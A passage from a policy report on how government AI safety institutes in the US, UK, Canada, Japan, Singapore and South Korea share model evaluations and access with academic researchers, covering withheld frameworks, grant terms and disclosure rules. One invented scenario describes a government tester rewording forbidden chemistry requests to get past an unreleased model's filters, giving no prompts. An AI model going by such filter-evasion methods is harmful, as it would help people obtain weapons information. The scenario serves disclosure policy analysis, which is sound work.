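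The June 2026 order put more of the testing into this category by classifying the cyber benchmarks. It contains no criteria for sharing the assessments with researchers, and its wording leaves some doubt about who decides. One sentence mentions both designating powerful models and sharing assessments, and the next gives "such a determination" to the NSA director. In the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), Senator Ted Budd took this to mean that the director decides when to share. The phrase more naturally refers to the designation, which would leave sharing to the agencies that run the process.

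Governments also share test results with each other. The 2024 agreement between the British and American institutes covers model access too, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. Both countries give extra protection to information that another government shares in confidence. Britain has a separate exemption from disclosure for it, and American officials can classify it. An academic who can't get a British test result from the British government therefore has little reason to ask the American government for it.

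### The refusal to release the American framework

The US government has used several of these rules together to keep secret its framework for reviewing models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed to the framework at a White House meeting on 4 August 2026. The reasons given for not publishing it were national security and that the document was still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw none for hiding how the programme works.

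Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked four agencies on 7 August for the text of the US AI evaluation framework, its participants, its terms and its legal authority. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the value of these records "is measured in weeks", because new models were already going through the process. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon produced 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides then narrowed the request to the most important records.

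More than two dozen organisations from the left and right also called for publication that month, according to Semafor. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warned that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government.

On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the records. It did so despite the September agreement to narrow the request, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) sets out what the government found and why it withheld everything:

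| Records | Pages | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1 (classified), 3 (secret under another statute), 5 (internal advice and deliberation) |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling developers which trusted partners could use a model early, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

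The other statute is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects cyber threat information that companies give the government. The office also said it could not separate any passage for release.

The office's case for withholding information looks strongest for the trusted partners' names. It explained that the names come from confidential customer lists it had received, and customer lists are a standard example of confidential business information. This also suggests that early access goes mainly to developers' existing customers, in which case few universities would get it. The messages begin five weeks before the framework's date, so the government was clearing partners before it had finished the rules.

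Exemption 5 fits the framework less well. It covers communications within and between agencies, so a court might well reject it if the companies received the same seven pages. The office also invoked the presidential communications privilege. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who had filed a separate request in August, had already argued that neither the office nor the agencies carrying out the order have executive privilege. The classification will be harder to overturn, because American judges usually defer to the government on national security. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

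### Findings too dangerous to publish

Even when no contract, statute or classification applies, an institute's staff still have to consider whether publication would do harm. If they have found a way around a safeguard, the risk depends mostly on timing, because the method is dangerous until the developer repairs the safeguard, and for longer if it also works on other companies' models. For a finding about weapons, there may be nothing to repair, so the details could stay dangerous indefinitely.

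Senior officials can overrule the staff's judgement, as they did when they halted US CAISI's public model reviews in June 2026. According to Gizmodo, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among those who gave the order, over concerns that criminals or terrorists could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. On 26 June, Budd asked the administration to let the centre publish as far as possible, because open findings help later researchers. In a letter of 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna pointed out that the administration's own AI Action Plan called for the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese models where appropriate (Khanna (2026)).

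US CAISI had published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which anyone can download and test without the developer's permission. If the halt includes those models, as Khanna's complaint implies, promises to developers can't fully explain it.

ABC News reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. On 24 November, however, the centre released a draft guide to measuring "uplift", which is how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February. The halt seems to affect results about particular models more than general methods.

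### A hypothetical finding

This case is invented, including the terms of the agreement. On 1 March 2027 a tester at US CAISI finds a way to reword forbidden chemistry requests so that they get past an unreleased model's filters. The method works in 40 of 100 attempts. The developer plans to release the model on 1 April. Its agreement with US CAISI is an ordinary memorandum. It keeps the model and its safeguards confidential and gives the developer 30 days to check any draft report for the developer's secrets.

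The tester tells the developer about the finding the same day. No university can hear about it yet, because even the model's existence is confidential. The centre sends the developer a draft report on 16 March, so the 30 days end on 15 April.

The developer asks the centre to remove a paragraph about how the filter works. The centre agrees, since any employee who published it could be prosecuted under the Trade Secrets Act. The centre leaves the success rate in, because government staff measured it and it reveals nothing about the filter's design.

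Some of the model's answers contain working steps towards making a chemical weapon. Government experts classify the transcripts of those answers, but not the success rate or a general description of the method.

The developer repairs the filter on 10 March. The tester then finds that the method also works on two other companies' released models. The centre decides for itself to warn both companies and wait until they have repaired their filters, which they do by 15 April.

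The report can then appear on 16 April, more than six weeks after the discovery and two weeks after the model's release. A university researcher would receive different parts of the finding at different times:

| Part of the finding | When the researcher could get it |
|---|---|
| The released model, with the repaired filter | 1 April, as an ordinary customer |
| The success rate and number of attempts | 16 April |
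| A general description of the method | 16 April |
| The exact prompts | Later, if the centre judges them safe, and perhaps only under a promise of secrecy |
| The design of the filter | Only if the developer agrees |
| The classified transcripts | Only with a clearance and a need to know, and not for publication |
| The model with its original filter | Only if the developer provides it |

The researcher could work out that the true success rate was probably between about 30 and 50 per cent, and could try the general method on the repaired model. But repeating the original experiment would require the exact prompts and the old filter.

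If the 2026 halt still applied, the April report would not appear, and the researcher would have to file a FOIA request. The centre's reply to a request made on 1 April would be due after 20 working days, on 29 April, but would probably come later. Protect Democracy waited 84 days for its refusal, even with a lawsuit, and a similar wait would last until 24 June. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer simple requests. At that pace, the reply would come on 19 September. If the agreement were a CRADA, the centre might be able to withhold the success rate until March 2032.

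If UK AISI had made the same discovery, DSIT would normally also have 20 working days to answer, or longer if it needed to weigh the public interest. It could use sections 41 and 43 to protect the filter's design and section 24 to protect the transcripts. It might withhold everything else as unfinished research while the tests continued. After the tests ended, the success rate would be the hardest part to withhold, because UK AISI would have measured it itself and disclosing a flaw that the developer had already repaired could do the developer little commercial harm.

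## What UK research grants give and leave out

UK AISI can fund outside researchers without sharing any secrets with them. It has run three grant programmes since 2024, with announced budgets totalling about £36 million, partly from other funders. A grantee who works only with public models has no developer's secrets to protect, so most of the legal obstacles to sharing don't apply. But a grant alone gives the grantee no information about unreleased models.

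| Programme | Announced | Application deadline | Grant size | Projects funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | May 2024 | November 2024 | Up to £200,000 | 20 |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | August 2025 | £50,000 to £200,000 | Unknown |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | September 2025 | £50,000 to £1 million | At least 60 |

### Systemic AI Safety Grants

The institute announced its first grants on 22 May 2024 in *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* (AISI, 2024), which invited researchers from any field. The first phase had £4 million of a planned £8.5 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*.

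These grants funded research on society more than on models. The programme's FAQ, UK AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, defined systemic safety as protecting societies and their infrastructure from the risks of using AI. It contrasted this with model safety, which includes testing models for harmful capabilities. A study of how schools, courts or hospitals would cope with new AI systems seldom requires an unreleased model, so the lack of early access probably made little difference to these grantees.

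The project leader had to work for an eligible organisation in the UK, although foreign partners could receive up to 30 per cent of the grant. Two public funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, ran the selection. Reviewers from outside the institute and the funding bodies assessed the applications, and the organisers reserved the right to draw up the shortlist partly at random. An expert panel then assessed the shortlist, and UK AISI made the final choice.

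UK AISI chose 20 projects. C2D3's *AI Safety Institute*, a notice from a data science centre at Cambridge University, described the package as £200,000 for 12 months, with computing resources where needed and contact with a community of experts. UK AISI planned a second phase of larger grants and intended to use the first phase to decide which subjects to fund.

### The Challenge Fund

Less than three weeks after changing its name, the institute opened a £5 million fund with a stronger focus on security. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* (5 March 2025) invited work on subjects such as AI misuse, human oversight and the protection of critical systems. Academic institutions and non-profits anywhere in the world could apply.

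The government said it would announce successful projects within 12 weeks, but UK AISI's own timetable allowed up to 12 weeks to shortlist an application, typically four to six weeks to develop it with the applicant, and up to 12 more to decide. Someone who applied on the opening day might therefore have waited until the end of September. UK AISI also planned at first to pay only when a project had finished, which would have excluded many small organisations. In June 2025, after applicants complained, it switched to monthly payments in arrears. By then it had received more than a hundred applications.

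The notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement website, gave a closing date of 1 August 2025. UK AISI's grants page did not list the number of awards. If the institute spent the whole £5 million, it would have funded between 25 and 100 projects at the advertised grant sizes.

UK AISI told applicants that their research could be used in real model testing. So it might run a grantee's new test on an unreleased model, but its description of the fund contains no offer to let the grantee take part or see the result.

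### The Alignment Project

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, without harmful side effects. UK AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with about £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities that includes Canadian and Australian public bodies. The funding had grown to £27 million by February 2026.

Eligibility was broader than in the earlier programmes. Universities, non-profits and companies from any country could apply, though companies might receive venture capital in exchange for a share of the business, rather than a grant. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), doctoral students could lead a project only if their university employed them. Independent researchers could also apply, and the institute would usually find them an organisation to manage the money.

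UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes a two-stage application process. Applicants first sent a form with up to 500 words on the problem they wanted to solve. The institute judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and useful in practice, and whether the team could deliver it. Shortlisted applicants then spent about four weeks improving their proposals with a "research sponsor", an expert assigned by the institute. A panel without any sponsors assessed the final versions, so that no sponsor would judge a proposal they had helped to write.

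UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reported in February 2026 that more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with an average grant of about £450,000. Fewer than one applicant in 13 succeeded, but about six in ten of those shortlisted did, so most applicants were rejected on the short form. The timetable allowed only a week between the deadline and the results. If the institute kept to it, reviewers had to sort more than a hundred proposals a day.

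Researchers who missed that round probably can't apply to a similar one for now. In February 2026 both the institute and the government promised another round for that summer, and UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* repeated the date. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* instead said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. The institute gave no reason for the change, but it still expected to run other academic grants.

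### What the grantees receive

Alignment Project grantees can receive four kinds of help, depending on the project:

- **Money** for salaries, equipment, travel, overheads, and licences for software or data.
- **Cloud computing** from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and other providers. A project can ask for dedicated hardware if it needs it for safety or security.
- **API credits** for using developers' models.
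- **A research sponsor**, who advises on the project and typically holds monthly calls with the grantee.

None of the programme's main documents offers access to unreleased models. The application guidance doesn't mention it, and neither do the 23 pages of clarifications, which cover details as small as how to calculate overheads. DSIT's standard grant agreement has no clause on it. The published descriptions of the Systemic AI Safety Grants and the Challenge Fund don't offer it either.

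API credits normally buy only an ordinary customer's access, with the safeguards on and the model's internals hidden. They still help, because a study that needs a million answers from an expensive model can cost more than a university department can afford. On its web page, the programme offers credits to grantees, but in a recruitment notice there it promises the institute's staff "priority access to top models".

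A sponsor could still arrange more for a particular project. The offer of dedicated hardware shows that the institute expected some grantees to do sensitive work, but that work could just as well be dangerous experiments on open models. Grantees' papers will be the best evidence, because authors normally name the models they used.

The sponsor may be the most valuable part of the package. A sponsor who has tested unreleased models may know which methods fail on them, and could spare a grantee months of work on one of those methods. The institute's promises to developers determine how much the sponsor may explain, and the grant agreement determines how much of that the grantee may repeat.

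### Who owns the results and who may publish them

Grantees own what they produce in all the programmes whose terms are public. Unless the funding body agreed otherwise in writing, the Systemic AI Safety Grants also required grantees to make every reasonable effort to share their findings with the public and release any software under an open-source licence.

DSIT published the agreement it uses for the Alignment Project grants it funds itself. The agreement gives the government a permanent, free, worldwide licence to use and publish the grantee's material in support of other projects, and the government can pass those rights to others. It doesn't require grantees to release software. If a university kept its code private, other researchers might still get it from the government, but only if the government decided to share it.

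The agreement doesn't require grantees to get approval before publishing a paper, and it lets them spend the grant on publication costs. They must acknowledge the department's support. They can't spend the grant on lobbying, but they can use it to give evidence to a parliamentary committee.

The confidentiality clause could matter more. Grantees may not disclose the department's confidential information without its written consent, except to people working on the project who need to know it. Confidential information is defined to include any information "derived from" it. A sponsor might tell a grantee that an unreleased model fails a certain kind of test, and the grantee might design an experiment around that fact. The department could then argue that the resulting paper reveals its confidential information, even if the grantee ran the experiment on a public model. The grantee could answer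 that the agreement gives the researcher ownership of the results, and it's unclear from the text which argument would win. A careful university would ask its sponsor to say in advance what is confidential.

The department can also suspend the grant or demand repayment if one of the recipient's employees "brings the Authority into disrepute". The clause is probably aimed at fraud and scandal, but a university might worry that it also covers a professor who publicly attacks the institute's work.

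These terms apply only to grants that DSIT funds, and partners may use different agreements. UK AISI said any restrictions on publication would depend on the project and its funder, and it told applicants to check with the funder before releasing results. An academic therefore could not tell when applying whether a funder would have a say over the paper.

### One project from application to result

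Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford University lead one of the 60 projects. They study optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. Today's optimisers can produce strong models, but researchers find it hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca had developed an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. In principle, this lets researchers calculate how likely training is to end in a given kind of solution.

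Under the programme's timetable, the Stanford team would have sent its short form by 10 September 2025 and its full proposal by 15 October. UK AISI planned to decide by 19 November and announced the grants in February 2026. The team then had to test the method on larger models and find out whether changing the attention blocks (the parts of a model that relate words to each other) speeds up training and whether the method can steer a model towards aligned behaviour.

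The announcement names no existing model. The researchers have to train models themselves to study training, so they need computing power much more than a developer's finished model. The same is largely true of the other two projects UK AISI chose to describe. LawZero, a Canadian non-profit, is building its own system, meant to be safe by design. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI.

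The three projects are a small sample of the 60, and the institute picked them to show variety. Still, a programme that offers no privileged access will tend to attract research that doesn't need it, so a group that wanted to study the internals of an unreleased Claude or GPT model had little reason to apply.

It is too early to judge the Stanford grant by its results. Neither the February announcement nor the programme's main page, as it stood in August, links any grant to a published paper. UK AISI recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, so those that began in early 2026 could run until early 2028. Earlier papers on Energy Conserving Descent aren't results of the grant, because the method predates it. Each grantee must send the institute a final report, but the guidance contains no promise to publish them.

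### Money from the developers

Anthropic and AWS have backed the Alignment Project since its launch. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total. The government gave no separate figures for Anthropic or Microsoft.

These companies also decide whether UK AISI may test their unreleased models, which gives the institute a second reason, besides research money, to stay on good terms with them. Each funder may score applications by its own criteria, so a developer could favour technical problems it wants solved over research that might embarrass it. A developer could also ask grantees for a say over what they publish, since UK AISI left that question open for each funder.

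There are good reasons not to worry too much about company funding. The money comes from more than a dozen organisations, and the institute leads the selection. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said that the hardest problems need "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". That is a sensible reason for a company to pay for work it doesn't control. The February contributions added £12 million to the programme. Because the grants come with no special access to models, a developer can't threaten to withdraw such access from a grantee who publishes something unwelcome.

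The two sides are hard to keep apart in a small field, as the advisory board shows. One member works for Google DeepMind, and another, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024. A third, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, which received a grant. None of this shows that anyone acted improperly. The institute said it would take conflicts of interest into account, and according to its documents, a separate selection board makes the funding decisions.

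The risk to individual papers looks small for grants that DSIT funds, because its agreement is public and has no approval clause. For grants that a developer funds, the risk depends on agreements that applicants could not read beforehand. UK AISI could remove most of the doubt by publishing those agreements and stating which funder paid for each project.

### A developer's grants that include model access

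Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, offers grants that do include model access. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* invited proposals for safety research on open-weight models, such as the company's own Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company gives up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for fine-tuning models. According to its *Safety Research Grants*, applications closed on 25 September 2026, and the company planned to review them within a week, then provide model access and support for up to six months.

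The company suggested fine-tuning a model to be better at defending computer systems, then measuring how much better it had also become at attacking them. It also suggested testing whether a model's safeguards survive further training meant to remove them.

The company asks for more control in return. Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026), dated 24 August, can be compared with DSIT's agreement:

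| | Alignment Project grant from DSIT | Thinking Machines grant |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Money, with computing and API credits where needed | Credits worth up to $50,000 |
| Models | No access promised beyond API credits | Open-weight models, and possibly the company's proprietary ones |
| Ownership of results | Grantee | Grantee |
| Funder's rights to use the results | To support other projects | For any legal purpose, including training its models |
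| Approval before publication | Not required | Required if the work uses the company's materials or mentions the company |
| Open licence | Not required | Required for anything the grantee publishes |

The approval rule covers almost any paper the programme could produce. A researcher who finds a serious flaw in Inkling can hardly describe it without mentioning the company or using its materials. The terms set no deadline for the company's answer and don't limit its reasons for refusing. The company encourages grantees to publish and may approve every paper, but grantees have no right to approval.

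The company also says only that it "may" provide the proprietary models, under separate terms, and it doesn't promise access to any model before its public release. So even this programme offers much less than the early access that UK AISI gets.

A researcher who dislikes the approval rule can turn down the grant, download the open weights and pay for the computing elsewhere. They can't do that with a closed model. If a developer let UK AISI's grantees use a closed model before release, it would probably want at least as much control over their papers as the approval rule gives.

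## Research programmes in Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea

UK AISI pays universities for research but tests models inside government. Four other countries put their institutes closer to existing researchers. Canada handed much of its institute's budget to a charity that funds academics. Japan and South Korea attached theirs to state technology agencies, and Singapore gave the job to a centre inside a university. These institutes can pass on only the access that developers give them, which may be very little, although local academics might expect more from them than British academics get from UK AISI.

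### Canada

The Canadian government announced the Canadian AI Safety Institute (Canadian AISI) on 12 November 2024, as Brooks (2024) reported in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*. It started with C$50 million over five years. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, the institute is an office inside that department. The office handles policy and international work, and two other bodies run the research. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity, funds projects academics propose. The National Research Council (NRC), the government's own research organisation, works on projects the government chooses.

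CIFAR received C$27 million for its programme, which it runs independently, according to Davidson (2026), in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*. By the end of March 2026 it had announced 24 projects:

| Awards | Announced | Projects | Funding for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst Projects, first round | June 2025 | 10 | C$100,000 for one year |
| Solution Networks | November 2025 | 2 | C$700,000 |
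| Alignment Project | February 2026 | 4 | C$165,000 for one year, possibly a second |
| Catalyst Projects, second round | March 2026 | 8 | Up to C$70,000 a year for two years |

The awards add up to about C$4.2 million before any extensions, less than a sixth of CIFAR's money. Each of the first Catalyst grants could support up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). The Solution Networks are longer collaborations. Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks* describes one on AI-generated content in courts and another on bias against dialects.

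Each of the four Canadian teams in the Alignment Project gets C$165,000, specialised computing and expert support (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The grant is worth roughly £90,000, about a fifth of the programme's average.

The second Catalyst round funded research on the social side of AI safety. CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) required one or two project leaders with faculty posts at Canadian universities, and the main leader had to come from the social sciences or humanities. People elsewhere could join a team. Davidson's *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (2026) lists the eight winning projects, one of which includes researchers from Cornell University, the non-profit FAR.AI and the company Goodfire.

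The call offered no access to models. Applicants had to explain what computing resources they needed and how they planned to get them, and computing could make up at most 20 per cent of a project's costs. On a full grant that is C$14,000 a year, or about US$10,000. If CIFAR counts API fees as computing, a developer charges US$10 per million tokens, and each answer takes 1,000 tokens, a researcher could buy about a million answers a year from a released model. That is plenty for most studies of chatbot behaviour, but someone looking for a failure that happens once in a million attempts would need about three million answers to be fairly sure of seeing it.

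Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is using an Alignment Project grant to adapt statistical tools for rare events, so that they can estimate failure rates so low that ordinary testing would never reveal them. Token probabilities from a closed model could make it possible to produce these estimates with much less work, but the published grant terms don't include them.

Most of the other projects don't need special access to models. Michael Inzlicht of the University of Toronto is studying how artificial empathy affects people's trust, and Semra Sevi, also at Toronto, is measuring how repeated conversations with a chatbot change voters' opinions. Both studies can use released products, which are arguably more suitable because the public uses them.

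Gauthier Gidel of Mila, an AI institute in Montréal, has more to gain from early access. His Catalyst project automates the search for vulnerabilities in language models, using optimisation and methods borrowed from attacks on image systems. Such methods often need gradients, so he can develop them on open models but can test them on an unreleased closed model only if someone with access lets him.

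The programme is more open with its results. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reports that the findings will be public and generally open source. Grantees also report to CIFAR and present their work to the programme's research council. The institute therefore learns a good deal from academics, but the call does not commit the institute to sharing anything from its own tests with them.

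The NRC's work is closer to government testing. By late 2025 the institute had started 13 projects with the NRC, on topics including deepfake detection, safe robots, the risks of autonomous agents, and benchmarks for evaluating models. Some involve Canadian and foreign partners. If a developer gave the Canadian AISI an unreleased model, NRC scientists would probably test it, because they already work for the government. CIFAR's independence protects academics from political direction, but it could also leave them outside any confidentiality agreement the institute signs.

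### What Canada has obtained from developers

Hemmadi's *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* reported that in November 2024 Canada had not decided whether to seek tests of models before release. The institute's clearest agreement since then is with Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models for businesses, which signed a memorandum of understanding with the government in June 2025. BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments* reported that Cohere said it would work with the institute on research into the practical risks of AI and stronger safeguards.

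A second memorandum followed on 19 August 2025, but the Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025) describes it as a plan to use AI in public services and help Canadian companies export AI. The minister's briefing lists a Cohere memorandum among the institute's partnerships for "AI safety research and testing", but this may refer to the June agreement. Neither announcement promises the institute access to an unreleased model.

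Canada's government put pressure on OpenAI in 2026, after news emerged that the company had banned a user who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had not alerted the police. On 10 April the AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Canada's AI safety institute now had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols", meaning its safety procedures (Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*). Later that month he said the process wasn't finished (Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*). Reading the protocols could show the institute how OpenAI handles a dangerous user, but wouldn't let anyone test a model.

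Solomon also told the Senate of Canada that the institute was having "very productive conversations" with Anthropic, but declined to give details. On 2 June 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the country's signals intelligence agency, gained access to Anthropic's Mythos, as Reevely and Osman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives Canada’s national cybersecurity agency access to Mythos model*. Anthropic had kept the model from the public because the model was skilled at exploiting software flaws. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* also says the government has access through the centre. Neither report mentions access for the Canadian AISI.

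About 200 organisations had access to Mythos by then, up from about 50, and Solomon would not name the other Canadian ones. They could include a university, which would probably have dealt directly with Anthropic. Canadian universities did so the following month, when Anthropic committed $10 million to Canadian institutions. Nichols (2026), in *Anthropic commits $10 million to Canadian institutions for AI research*, reported that the company was offering Claude credits to leading universities and AI institutes. Like the Alignment Project's credits, these probably buy only ordinary access, but the $10 million is more than twice what CIFAR had awarded through its safety programme by March.

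The institute may soon have more to share. On 4 June 2026 the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) launched a national AI strategy that expands the institute's capacity for "transparent evaluations of AI models". According to Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures*, the expansion includes another C$50 million, equal to the institute's original budget.

Canada could also learn from British tests. On 13 October 2026 the two governments renewed a partnership under which their institutes will exchange information on frontier models and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says sensitive reports will go through the channels of the Five Eyes, the two countries' intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. CIFAR's grantees would not normally see those reports.

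### Japan

Japan's institute opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a government agency that works on software, digital skills and cybersecurity. The institute works across government more than Canada's does. The EU-Japan Centre for Industrial Cooperation (2024) reported that the Cabinet Office and several ministries would take part. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025), 12 ministries and agencies and five related organisations participate, and IPA provides the secretariat. The institute studies safety standards and evaluation methods, and works with its counterparts abroad.

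Japan's institute relies on existing research bodies instead of running a large open competition like the Alignment Project. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) describes a partnership agreement with four of them: the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), the National Institute of Informatics (NII) and RIKEN. The partners do joint research with the institute and give it advice and information.

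The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AISIパートナーシップにおけるAIの安全性に係る取組の紹介* (September 2025, in Japanese) lists 20 research themes from these four bodies and IPA. AIST develops standards and methods for evaluating AI in particular industries. NICT works on checking language models' answers against information from the web. RIKEN analyses the principles behind adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. The list gives no budgets, so it's unclear how much of this research the partners would have funded anyway.

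NII has the closest ties to universities because it exists partly to serve them. Its six themes are also the most relevant to outside researchers, and include datasets for testing the safety of language models, large-scale human evaluation, and automated red teaming over several turns of conversation. NII also leads a multi-organisation project to develop a fully open Japanese language model. Academics could study the model's internals freely, although their results might not hold for frontier models.

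Companies take part separately. In the 2025 financial year, the institute ran a task force that discussed problems with its evaluation tools and what to add to them, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). The 11 named members include NTT, NEC, Fujitsu, Preferred Networks and Microsoft. None is a university, although the list ends with "Others". NICT also has a consortium with KDDI, NEC, TOPPAN and other companies, which is developing ways to train AI on confidential data from several organisations, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025).

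The partnership mainly benefits researchers at the partner bodies. A professor elsewhere would probably need to join one of their projects, or use the datasets and methods once they are public.

Anthropic announced a memorandum of cooperation with the Japan AI Safety Institute in October 2025, when it opened its Tokyo office. The agreement concerns AI evaluation, but it may not include unreleased models. Microsoft's place on the task force doesn't show that the institute can test Microsoft's models early either. In its 2025 report, the institute still listed developing its own evaluation capabilities as a future task, so it would have trouble making full use of early access.

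### Singapore

Singapore designated an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), as its AI safety institute. The centre already researched privacy, digital identity and other ways of making technology trustworthy. Digital Trust Centre's *About Us* lists S$50 million in funding from a government agency and the National Research Foundation, starting on 1 October 2022. The funding began more than a year before Britain set up the first AI safety institute, so it is not a budget for AI safety alone.

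According to the Digital Trust Centre, the institute's initial subjects are testing and evaluation, the safe design and deployment of models, content assurance, and governance. The institute also aims to bring Singapore's researchers together. Researchers can do useful work on released models in all of these subjects.

The Digital Trust Centre's main grant competition, the *Research Grant Call*, offered up to S$2 million per project over three years, including overheads, which was much more than CIFAR's offered. But applications closed on 30 August 2023, before any country had an AI safety institute, and applicants had to explain the benefit to digital trust, not to AI safety. These grants are therefore weak evidence of whether the institute would share access with researchers today.

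A second scheme required universities and research institutes to work with companies that have a presence in Singapore on developing technology the companies could use (Digital Trust Centre's *Innovation Grant Call*). Digital Trust Centre's *Grant Calls* lists four subject areas for both schemes, including ways to analyse data without exposing private information. The area closest to evaluating AI models is trusted accreditation, which covers tools for testing and auditing products.

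Because the institute is inside a university, it is harder to say who counts as an outside researcher. If a developer gave the institute a model, an NTU scientist on its staff could test it as an insider. A colleague in another NTU department might still need permission, and so would a professor at the National University of Singapore. The developer's agreement would determine who may test the model, regardless of who employs them. Developers may also hesitate to send secrets to a campus open to students and visitors, unless the centre can keep its testing separate.

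It is unclear how much model access developers give the Singaporean institute. If it has access to share, its location makes sharing easier, because its staff already work alongside academics.

### South Korea

South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 as part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government-funded research agency. It planned to start with 10 ETRI employees and staff on loan from other institutions, and to add about 20 people after 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. It has divisions for policy, evaluation and technology. Its first director, Kim Myuhng-joo, was previously a university professor of information security.

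When South Korea's institute opened, 24 companies, universities and research institutes formed a consortium with it and signed a memorandum to cooperate on research, policy and the evaluation of AI safety. The companies include Naver, KT and Kakao, and the universities include Seoul National University, KAIST and Korea University (The Korea Times, 2024).

Members offer help to the institute, whereas CIFAR's grantees receive money. The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reports Kim as saying that each company and university had presented what it could contribute. The institute had good reason to ask for help because it had so few staff. The same article describes a shortage of people for international work and attributes it partly to the institute's position under ETRI. The memorandum gives little detail on how much money, if any,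 a university would get for its contribution.

The Korea AI Safety Institute's *Collaboration* page describes a platform for sharing people, technology, infrastructure, and information on safety technology and policy. That could help a university lab that needs computing or test data. Sharing information within a consortium is easier than publishing it, because a company can consent to sharing with a known group of members.

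Naver, KT and Kakao, which develop their own language models, belong to the same consortium as Korean academics. In principle, a company could let the institute and a university test a model together. It's unclear whether any has done so, or whether an American developer gives the institute early access. Kim stressed that the institute would support Korean companies and not regulate them. That should make companies more willing to cooperate, but it could also make the institute reluctant to publish an academic partner's results if they would embarrass a company.

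The institute also works with researchers abroad. *Putting Research into Policy Action* (December 2025), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes a collaboration between the two bodies on AI risks. IST is an American non-profit that brings together developers, security experts and policymakers, so the collaboration shows that organisations can work with the institute without joining the consortium.

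### Joint tests by the international network

All four institutes belong to an international network that launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members also include the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The network has run several joint tests, which might have let institutes with little model access learn from those with more.

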